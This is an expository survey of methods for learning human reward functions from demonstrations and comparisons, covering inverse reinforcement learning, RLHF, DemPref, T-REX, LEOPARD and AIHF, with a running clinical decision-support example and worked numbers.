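# Recovering human preferences and decision policies from feedback and demonstrations: methods and evidence

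## How preferences are inferred from decisions and from stated judgements

Preference inference uses what a person does, or what she says is better, to work out what she values and how she decides. The two main families of methods are inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). IRL starts from recorded decisions and searches for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, under which those decisions make sense. RLHF starts from a person's judgements, usually comparisons between two options, fits a reward function to them, and then trains a computer program to score well on it. Economists have inferred preferences from recorded decisions since the 1980s under another name. Developers use RLHF to train large language models, which begin as text predictors, to follow instructions.

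Suppose a clinician treats people with high blood pressure. At each visit she looks at the readings, the laboratory results and the patient's complaints, then raises the dose, adds a second drug, switches drugs or waits. Her hospital wants a decision-support system that recommends a treatment at each visit but leaves the decision to her. The developers have several years of her prescriptions, and they can also show her pairs of treatment courses and ask which is better. Health economists are already interested in such data. One motive for the field, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), is to measure the trade-offs between risk and benefit implicit in physicians' treatment decisions.

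### Three targets

The hospital might want to predict what the clinician will do, infer what she values, or recommend what would be good for the patient. *Basis for Intentions* (2022), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, similarly distinguishes imitation, explanation and transfer, and adds that an application may use the learned policy, the learned reward or both. Descriptions of these methods often don't distinguish the aims, though success at one does not establish success at another.

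Suppose the clinician starts almost every new patient on the same cheap diuretic. A program that had learned only this pattern would predict her prescriptions well without showing why she makes them. She may put great weight on cost, think the diuretic works best, or have a pharmacy that stocks little else. A change in prices or stock would distinguish these explanations, but no number of records from years without such a change would.

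Suppose the developers learned exactly how she weighs a prevented stroke against a month of dizziness. To advise her, they would still need to know how much each drug changes the risk of stroke and of dizziness for the patient she is treating. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of economists' and computer scientists' methods, makes the general point that extensive training on an accurate reward function may not produce good performance if the model of the environment is poor.

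A learned policy can also perform well without recovering the expert's values. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm yields a policy whose performance is close to the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Prediction and recommendation can also conflict. A perfect predictor of the clinician repeats her mistakes, while useful advice will sometimes differ from what she would have done, and a test of predictive accuracy counts every such difference as an error.

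### The decision problem and its parts

Nearly all the methods model the clinician's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (the patient's condition and history at a visit), a set of actions a (the available treatments), and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ at the next visit. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. This condition is demanding for a patient, because the state has to include even an allergic reaction from five years ago if it still matters.

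A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) scores each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 says how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future. The value of following a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

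and the value of taking one particular action first is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Q is the quantity a forward-looking clinician cares about. A drug with unpleasant effects this month has a low r and may still have the highest Q.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function r and searches for a good policy by trial and error, in the environment or a simulation of it, while inverse reinforcement learning infers r from known behaviour. A demonstration is a recorded decision, or a sequence of them, by the person whose preferences the developers want to learn, such as the decisions in one patient's chart over a year. A comparison is the same person's statement that one of two options or courses of events is better.

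### From values to choices

If the clinician always chose the action with the highest Q, she would always treat two patients in the same recorded state alike. Real decision-makers do not, so the methods need a choice model, an assumed link between a person's reward function and the probability of each choice. The most common one is the softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she picks the best action more and more reliably, and in the limit she never errs. Between two treatments whose Q values differ by one unit, she picks the better about 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3. The model has a built-in claim about mistakes: small ones are common and costly ones rare.

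With only two options, a and b, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(β Q(s, a)) gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)])).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It has the same form as the Elo system for rating chess players. The difference in reward between two treatment courses gives the probability that the clinician prefers one of them, just as the difference in rating between two players gives the probability that one beats the other. When she compares whole courses of events, the model uses the sum of the rewards along each course instead of Q.

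Only differences enter the formula, and only after multiplication by β. Adding ten to every option changes nothing, and doubling all the rewards while halving β changes nothing either. (Readers who go to the literature should know that the symbols vary. Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor, and their σ is the inverse of the rationality coefficient.)

### Learning a reward from decisions

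Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour its standard form. They described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two assume that the whole policy is known, and the third uses a finite set of recorded trajectories. The main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that favours the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin.

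That rule works better for a flawless expert than for a real one. If the clinician is sometimes tired or responds to something the records omit, there may be no reward function that makes her behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Abbeel and Ng had meanwhile shown how to match an expert's performance without identifying its reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation, and proved that a policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert must earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights. But many policies and mixtures of policies match the same totals.

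Many probability distributions over courses of events can match the demonstrated features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a principle from statistical physics to choose the one with the greatest entropy. This distribution spreads probability as evenly as the match allows, so it adds no preference that the data do not require. When the outcomes of actions are certain, it gives a course of events a probability proportional to exp(θ · f), where f lists the features the course accumulates, θ lists their weights, and θ · f is the reward. Courses with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a course exponentially more likely. The distribution is a softmax over whole courses of events, with β absorbed into the weights.

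Fitting the weights is an iterative process. For example, the two features of a year of treatment might be the number of months with blood pressure under control and the number with dizziness, and the clinician's patients might average 8 and 1 respectively.

1. Guess the weights. Start with 1 for control and 0 for dizziness, as if she cared only about the readings.
2. Solve for the policy. Working backwards from the last visit, compute for each state the total exponentiated reward of everything that could follow. The share of that total lying behind each action is the probability of the action.
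3. Work out what the policy would lead to. Starting from the mix of new patients, follow the policy forwards and count the expected visits to each state. Say this gives 9 months of control and 4 of dizziness.
4. Compare with the records and update. The demonstrated features minus the expected ones are −1 and −3. With a step size of 0.1 the new weights are 0.9 and −0.3, and the model now counts dizziness as a cost.
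5. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the expected features equal the demonstrated ones.

The difference in step 4 is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the loop also finds the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable. If it ended at 0.8 for control and −1.2 for dizziness, the developers would infer that a month of dizziness matters as much to her as a month and a half of control. That inference depends on the feature list. If she also avoids drugs that need frequent blood tests, and no feature records the tests, the loop will adjust the weights on control and dizziness to compensate.

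Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the model described each route by 22 features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The model was tested on 7,403 trips that were not used to fit it, with the start and destination given. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The model's route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53 per cent of trips, while the fastest route did so on 43 per cent. The inferred preferences therefore improved prediction, though travel time alone accounted for most of the overlap. These measures don't show whether the weight the model learned for left turns matches how much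 drivers want to avoid them.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead represents uncertainty about the reward as a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function, uses the softmax to compute how probable the expert's actions would be under each, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. This is useful for the hospital because the system can flag the disagreement or request guidance when plausible reward functions lead to different recommendations. The drawback is that the method needs more computation, since it has to sample many candidate rewards and solve a decision problem for each.

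The Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods also use the softmax differently, as a small example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. The road forks at A; one branch is a single route, and the other later splits into two. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The Bayesian method's choice model applies the softmax at each fork, to the value of the best continuation, so it gives half to the single route and a quarter to each of the others. Its probabilities change on the return trip because the forks come in a different order, although the roads are the same. Similarly, a treatment that leaves many good follow-up options open would get a lower probability under this model than under the maximum-entropy model. On the taxi data, the maximum-entropy version did only slightly better, with a route overlap of 78.8 per cent against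 77.3 per cent.

The 2008 method handled random outcomes only approximately. This matters more in medicine than in driving, because patients respond to drugs unpredictably, while drivers can count on a turn taking them where the map shows. Rawat and Rust explain that the method's entropy term included the randomness of the environment as well as that of the person, which biased the model towards risk-seeking. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. Other work adapted the method to larger problems. The original algorithm needs a list of all the states and known transition probabilities, and it solves the whole decision problem at every update. Guided Cost Learning, from 2016, used neural networks for the reward and sampled trajectories for the expected features, and it improved the policy for only a few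 steps between updates instead of solving for it afresh.

### Why infer a reward at all?

Behaviour cloning is a much simpler way to use the clinician's records. It treats each visit as a labelled example, with the patient's state as the input and the treatment the clinician chose as the correct answer, and trains a program to give the same answers. It doesn't require a choice model, transition probabilities or the assumption that the clinician is pursuing a goal.

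A cloned policy can fail when it acts on its own. Supervised learning assumes that the cases met in use resemble those in training, but a policy's own actions determine which states come next. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, explains that an imperfect copy drifts into states the expert would not have reached, where its errors compound. Suppose the cloned policy doses a little too high. After some months the patient's potassium reaches a level the clinician never allowed, so the records don't show how she would treat it, and the program's next choice is a guess. One remedy is to have the expert label the states the program reaches, then retrain on the enlarged data. A system that only advises drifts less because the clinician corrects the treatment at every visit, but the danger grows if she tends to accept its proposals.

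A reward function applies to states that nobody demonstrated. If the developers know that the clinician wants to control blood pressure and avoid dangerous potassium levels, and can predict how patients will respond to treatment, a planning algorithm can work out what to do at a potassium level that doesn't appear in her records. Her aims may also stay the same when a new drug arrives or a price falls, while the best actions change.

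Some evidence supports this. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) in which a simulated four-legged robot had two of its legs disabled. A policy trained to match the expert's pattern of states and actions then failed completely. But when the disabled robot was retrained with a reward learned by adversarial IRL, a method built to separate the reward from the effects of the environment, it learned to crawl. Rawat and Rust also cite economic studies in which a model of preferences, fitted only to the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is a harder test than the one involving taxi drivers, because the model had to predict choices under conditions absent from its data.

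IRL generalises better than behaviour cloning only when the learned reward captures aims instead of habits, and a good fit to the records cannot show that it does. In an extreme case from Rawat and Rust's survey, the reward is the logarithm of the clinician's own choice probabilities, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), and β is 1. The softmax then gives back her policy exactly, because the exponential of a logarithm returns the original number. Her choice probabilities in any state add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so every state has a future value of zero. The reward fits the records perfectly, but future states would not affect the choices of a planner that used it. In a different hospital, with different patients and different drug responses, the planner would prescribe just as before, so using this reward is equivalent to behaviour cloning. Rawat and Rust also give the example of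 a self-driving car with a reward learned in city traffic, which may fail on country roads if the method confused the drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can sometimes judge behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. No one can show a robot with a very non-human body how to move its joints, and a clinician cannot demonstrate how to manage a case she has never had, though she may still recognise a good outcome. Such judgements can be used to learn rewards, by asking people to compare outcomes. Earlier work had done this in small problems or with hand-built features, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks, video games and simulated robots.

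The system trains two networks, a policy and an estimate of the reward function, using three processes that run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the system shows a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and she says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. In the third, the reward network trains on all the answers so far, which updates the estimate used to train the policy.

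Fitting the reward uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β set to 1. For each pair, the network adds up its predicted reward over each clip, and the formula turns the difference into a probability that the person prefers the first. The fit minimises the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person in fact gave:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) ].

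Here μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if she preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if she preferred the second, and one half each if she called them equal. Pairs she could not compare are excluded. If she preferred one clip and the network gave that answer a probability of 0.9, the pair adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Minimising the loss raises the predicted reward of the clip she preferred relative to the other, most strongly where the network gave her answer a low probability.

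Christiano and colleagues adjusted the choice model to allow for the mistakes any human teacher might make, by assuming that the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, so a single accidental answer on an obvious pair would strongly affect the estimate. With the change, the predicted probability of any answer stays between 5 and 95 per cent. They also trained several reward networks on different samples of the answers and chose for comparison the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. This is a sensible use of a person's time, but it made performance worse in some of their tasks.

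Giving the feedback took little human time. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. The experiments with human feedback needed between half an hour and five hours of their work, and the feedback covered less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions with its environment. A person could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function, in about an hour of comparisons. Collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Researchers call this kind of exploitation overoptimisation, in which the score rises while the real quality falls.

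These experiments differ from the hospital case in two ways. The contractors watched a second or two of movement, whereas the clinician would have to judge months of treatment from a summary. The policy was also trained for many hours in games and simulators, where a bad action harms no one. Developers cannot let a policy experiment on patients, so they need either a trustworthy simulation of how patients respond or a way to learn from existing records alone.

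The second problem does not arise with language models, because producing a trial answer takes little effort and harms nobody. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on current practice, describes the standard sequence. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on answers written by experts, which is behaviour cloning with the question as the state and the answer as the action. Next, they fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as the robot experiments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

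### The same equation in economics

Economists derived the softmax differently, using dynamic discrete choice models in which the clinician sees more than the analyst does. Her payoff from treatment a is the recorded part, Q(s, a), plus a private term ε(a) for whatever the chart leaves out, such as a patient's evident reluctance or a remark by the family. She always picks the treatment with the highest total, but her choices look random to the analyst because he cannot see ε. If the private terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability that treatment a has the highest total is exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

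In entropy-regularised IRL, the version that grew out of the maximum-entropy method, there are no private terms. The clinician chooses a set of probabilities q over the treatments, and she maximises her expected Q plus the entropy of q, which rewards her for spreading her choices:

maximise Σ_a q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ_a q(a) log q(a).

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log q(a) = Q(s, a) plus a constant. So q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is again the softmax. Kang proves that the match extends to the whole sequence of decisions. Both models assign every state the same future value, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated Q values, so the same reward function and discount factor yield the same policy. The proof assumes that the private terms average zero and have a spread matching the weight on entropy. A different average shifts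 all the values by a constant without changing the choices.

As Kang notes, recorded states and actions therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, however much data there is. Each field can borrow the other's algorithms to fit the data, but the ambiguity is a problem for anyone building a system to advise clinicians. The system should defer to a clinician if her departures from the predicted treatment reflect things she saw that the chart omits, but flag them if they are lapses. In their usual form, both accounts also assume that her beliefs about the drugs' effects are correct, so an error in those beliefs appears in the estimates as an odd preference.

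Economists want the reward function so that they can forecast what people would do under conditions nobody has tried, and it should interest a hospital for the same reason. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data give almost no direct evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the market would settle under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what buyers value and expect.

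### What each kind of data leaves out

Demonstrations cover only what the person did. If a clinician never prescribes a certain drug, her records suggest that she ranks it below the alternatives, but they hardly show by how much, or whether she would use it if the alternatives failed. Demonstrations also leave the alternatives uncertain. Zeng and colleagues point out that the likelihood of a demonstration depends on every action available at the time, because the softmax divides by a sum over all of them. A chart lists the treatment the clinician chose but seldom the others she considered, so developers have to guess whether she rejected a drug or never thought of it.

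A comparison has no such gap, since both options are specified, and the developers can ask about cases that have never come up in the clinician's practice. But each answer conveys little information. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, and less when it is predictable. If the developers were already 90 per cent sure what she would say, it carries about half a bit. Allowing "equally good" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits. Seven hundred two-way comparisons, a number Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, therefore convey at most 700 bits about the person's preferences. A single patient's chart with 20 visits and eight possible treatments at each can carry up to 60 bits, and the clinician produces it in her ordinary work, but all of that information concerns the states this patient passed through.

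## Methods that combine demonstrations with feedback

Since records and comparisons leave out different information, several research groups have built methods that use both. These methods differ mainly in how they use a demonstration. Some copy it before any reward function exists. Others treat it as evidence about the reward function, or as the preferred option in a comparison. This choice affects how far the system can depart from what the clinician did, and how much her records count when her stated judgements contradict them.

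### Imitation first, comparisons afterwards

The simplest approach uses demonstrations and feedback one after the other. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) developed it for video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, to remedy two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. A policy that starts from random behaviour seldom reaches the interesting parts of a game, so the person compares clips that are much alike. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of the person's time. Their procedure has six steps.

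1. An expert plays the game, and the system records every screen and action.
2. The policy trains on the recordings by imitation alone.
3. The policy plays, and a person compares pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
4. A reward network trains on her answers with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. The policy trains on the recordings again, now with predicted rewards attached, because part of its learning rule needs a reward for every recorded step.
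6. The policy plays and learns from the predicted reward, the person compares new clips, and the reward network trains on the growing set of answers. This step repeats until training ends.

Imitation continues during the last step. The policy network estimates Q for each action, and its loss includes a penalty whenever the estimate for the expert's recorded action doesn't exceed the estimate for every other action by a fixed margin. The recordings also stay in the training data permanently, while the policy's own older play drops out. If the policy discovers a better move than the expert's in a recorded state, the loss therefore penalizes it for preferring that move. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, say this penalty is why the resulting policies often perform worse than the demonstrator.

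The procedure requires an environment in which the policy can act and a person who is available throughout training. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the main loop. Contractors in the earlier robot experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that pace the full schedule would take about six to nine hours of work. In a hospital, the problem of experimenting on patients would arise at the third step, when the imitating policy first acts.

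Developers of language models follow the same order but link the stages differently. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the final stage maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, multiplied by a strength λ. The best policy under this rule is

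π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ),

where x is the question, y is an answer and π_ref is the imitation-trained model. The demonstrations enter as a multiplier. If the experts' answers taught the model to give some answer a probability near zero, only a very large reward can make that answer likely.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, argue that sequential training can waste information. Information found only in the demonstrations may be lost during the later stage, or may never influence the policy if it explores too little. Sequential training also has no clear place for other evidence, such as records of treatment that went badly or a ranking of the demonstrations.

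### Demonstrations as a starting point for questions

A Bayesian method keeps the demonstrations in play by turning them into a probability distribution over reward functions, which later answers then revise. DemPref, an algorithm by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, does this for robots. Data from people controlling physical robots are expensive, so the method makes strong assumptions in order to learn from few examples. The reward of a trajectory ξ (a course of events) is ω · Φ(ξ), where Φ lists known features of the trajectory and ω lists the unknown weights. Given a prior P(ω) and a set of demonstrations, the starting distribution is

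b₀(ω) ∝ P(ω) exp(β_D ω · Σ Φ(ξ)),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and β_D is a rationality coefficient for demonstrations only. The system then shows the person two or more trajectories, she picks the best, and Bayes' rule updates the distribution. The questions stop when the expected benefit of the next one no longer covers its cost, such as the person's time.

DemPref looks for questions whose answers would reduce its uncertainty about ω and which the person can answer reliably. Some questions meet only the first condition. Suppose an autonomous car should merge at some speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour, with every speed equally likely to be the right one. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would divide the range in half, but she could not tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration is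 equally informative whenever the person gives it, whereas the system can fit each question to what it has already learned.

To see how demonstrations and feedback combine, suppose a clinician chooses among three treatments for a serious illness, each with a score for survival and a score for burden. Her reward is w × survival − (1 − w) × burden. The developers consider 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely values of w and set β to 5.

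| Treatment | Survival | Burden | Reward if w = 0.3 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

According to the records, she chose B when all three were available. The softmax gives that choice a probability of 0.37 if w is 0.3, 0.39 if it is 0.5 and 0.33 if it is 0.7. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities of 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30 for the three values of w. The developers have learned almost nothing, because B is a compromise that she might well choose whatever her priorities.

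Next they can ask her to compare two treatments. If they ask about A and C, the chance that she prefers A is 0.23, 0.50 or 0.77, depending on w. The chances range only from 0.28 to 0.61 for A or B, and from 0.44 to 0.68 for B or C, so the question about A and C separates the three hypotheses best. She says A is better than C. The probabilities of the three hypotheses become 0.16, 0.37 and 0.47, and the developers now have some reason to think that survival matters more to her than burden.

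The comparison was more informative here because the developers could choose it. They would have learned more from a different record. If she had chosen C from the three, the probabilities after that single decision would have been 0.51, 0.32 and 0.17.

The example also shows a problem with DemPref's starting distribution. The formula for b₀ leaves out the denominator of the softmax, although the denominator also depends on the weights. Applied to the choice of B, the shortened formula gives 0.11, 0.26 and 0.64. This result favors high w because all three treatments have higher rewards when w is high, so it is not strong evidence that the clinician puts survival first. Leaving out the denominator is harmless only when it is about the same for every set of weights. Bıyık and colleagues say that DemPref can use other choice models, so developers could restore the denominator, but they would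 then have to compute it.

### Demonstrations turned into comparisons

Both of these designs assume that the demonstrations are good. If they are poor, a reward function that makes them look nearly optimal is wrong. Brown, Goo and colleagues designed T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) for this case. It takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward function that gives higher total reward to those ranked higher.

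The algorithm draws two demonstrations at random, cuts a piece of the same length from each, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. A neural network then learns to give the better piece a higher total reward, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In one robot simulation, the algorithm drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step pieces from nine ranked demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

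T-REX requires less computation than most IRL methods. In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe a major drawback of IRL: most of its algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem at every iteration. T-REX solves only one, after fitting the reward. Fitting the reward is a simple classification task that requires no environment, transition probabilities or record of the demonstrator's actions. The ranking also rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, since that function would score all demonstrations equally.

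T-REX depends on two assumptions. The first is that labelling errors average out over many pairs. These errors arise because the demonstrations are cut into pieces, and a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch. The second is that whatever separates poor behaviour from fair behaviour will also separate fair from excellent. This second assumption could be dangerous in medicine. If most of the recorded patients received too little of a drug, the better courses of treatment would tend to be those with higher doses, and a reward fitted to that ranking could favour doses higher than any in the records.

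The ranking can come from pairwise judgements or ratings. Brown, Goo and colleagues also tried ranking by time, assuming that a learner improves with practice. If a hospital ranked its records by how the patients fared, the ranking would partly reflect how ill they were at the start, and so would the reward function learned from it.

D-REX, a successor from the same year, needs no human ranking. It uses behavioural cloning to train a policy on the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, and ranks the resulting behaviour from least noise to most. This works if the cloned policy is clearly better than random behaviour and if noise reliably makes it worse. The learned reward then extrapolates the improvement from random behaviour to the cloned policy.

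Ibarz and colleagues had already converted demonstrations into comparisons in a more limited way. Whenever their system selected a clip of the policy's initial play for human comparison, it also paired that clip with one from the expert's recordings and labelled the expert's clip as better. Each human comparison of initial play therefore produced two automatic ones. They applied these labels only to play from before the main loop, when the expert was most likely to outperform the policy.

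### Feedback as a choice from a set

A demonstration need not become a comparison between two things. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from some set of options, which the person makes roughly in line with her reward function. To interpret a new kind of feedback, developers have to specify the set C of options she could have picked and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory that has a reward. The probability that she picks option c is then

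P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. For a comparison, C contains the two trajectories on show. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. In both cases ψ leaves the options as they are.

The grounding function matters more when feedback is indirect. Suppose someone can either switch a robot off or do nothing, and she switches it off. The grounding function maps switching it off to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Her action is therefore a comparison between those two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues give similar translations for spoken instructions, physical corrections of a robot's arm, and the state in which people leave a room. In the hospital, a clinician who dismisses a recommendation could have accepted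 it, so a dismissal might count as a preference for the treatment she prescribed instead. Each such event yields a likelihood for the same reward function, and Bayes' rule multiplies these likelihoods, as it did for the choice of B and the answer about A and C.

They also justify the softmax. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by ε on average. The softmax is the probability distribution that assumes nothing further, and a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. On this reading, β measures how far from optimal she is on average, but not whether her errors lean in one direction.

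The main risk is assuming the wrong set of options. In the example, the choice of B was nearly uninformative because the developers assumed that all three treatments were available. If the clinician had considered only B and C, the same record would give probabilities of 0.26, 0.33 and 0.40 for the three values of w. If she had considered only A and B, it would give 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. The record could therefore be evidence that she favours survival or a low burden, depending on which other treatment she considered.

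Computing the sum is a second difficulty. The set of all possible trajectories is usually far too large to enumerate, so practical methods approximate the denominator by sampling or restrict the form of the reward. LEOPARD, the algorithm that Brown, Ek and Mullins introduced in 2025, avoids this by comparing only trajectories that it has actually observed. It represents feedback as partial orderings, which are rankings that may leave some pairs of items unranked. Each ordering j has its own rationality coefficient β_j. For each trajectory τ in the ordering, the likelihood contains the factor

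exp(β_j R(τ)) / [exp(β_j R(τ)) + Σ exp(β_j R(τ′))],

where R is the total reward of a trajectory and the sum runs over all the trajectories τ′ that the ordering places below τ. The full likelihood is the product of these factors over all trajectories and all orderings.

A comparison is an ordering of two items. The factor for the preferred item is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the factor for the other item is 1 because nothing ranks below it. A demonstration ranks above everything the policy has done so far. Suppose the clinician has supplied a good course of treatment d₁ and a slightly worse one d₂, and the policy has produced a₁ and a₂. The factor for d₁ is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards for all four courses. The factor for d₂ is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum for d₂, a₁ and a₂. LEOPARD can also learn from failures by ranking them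 below the policy's behaviour. In a hospital, these might be treatments that a review found to be wrong.

The fitting procedure minimises the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on abrupt changes in reward along a trajectory. If this loss is below log 2, every factor in the likelihood is greater than one half. Each trajectory's exponentiated reward then exceeds the sum of the exponentiated rewards of the trajectories ranked below it, so the learned reward agrees with every judgement in the data.

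LEOPARD alternates between fitting the reward, training the policy and collecting new comparisons, so it needs an environment in which the policy can act. It also ranks the clinician's demonstrations above the policy's behaviour throughout training. If the policy comes to outperform the clinician, that ranking becomes false, and only comparisons can correct it. LEOPARD ranks failed demonstrations below the policy's behaviour, which can be wrong from the start. In one test environment the policy's early attempts were often as bad as the failed demonstrations, so Brown, Ek and Mullins had to drop that ranking.

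### One objective for both sources

Demonstrations can also keep their standard IRL likelihood and share a reward function with the comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, call their version Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It chooses the parameters θ of a reward function to maximise

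L(θ) = w₁ L₁(θ) + L₂(θ).

L₁ is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π_θ, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty for departing from an initial policy. Here θ denotes the parameters of the reward function. L₂ is the average log-likelihood of the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward function must therefore fit both the expert's answers and the annotators' judgements.

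Setting w₁ to zero leaves only L₂. The reward then depends only on the comparisons, and finding the best policy for it becomes a separate problem, so the result is the reward-fitting and reinforcement learning stages of RLHF. L₂ has no weight in the formula, but dropping it leaves IRL in its maximum-likelihood form, which amounts to the maximum-entropy method when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the reward can take any value for each option and there is only one decision, the fitted policy reproduces how often the expert chose each option, just as behaviour cloning does.

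Each round of the algorithm has three steps.

1. Improve the policy for the current reward function with a standard reinforcement learning method.
2. Draw one demonstration, one trajectory from the policy and one compared pair.
3. Adjust θ to raise the reward of the demonstration and lower that of the policy's trajectory, with weight w₁. At the same time, raise the reward of the preferred item in the pair and lower that of the other, by more if the model had given the person's answer a low probability.

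Without the comparisons, the third step is the familiar IRL update. AIHF takes more computation than fitting a reward once because the policy has to change every time the reward does. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by only improving the policy in each round instead of solving for the best one. They prove that the procedure still approaches a point where small changes to θ no longer help, though that point may not be the best overall. A variant that needs less computation drops the separate reward function and fits the policy directly to both kinds of data. When w₁ is zero, this variant becomes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on comparisons without a reward model.

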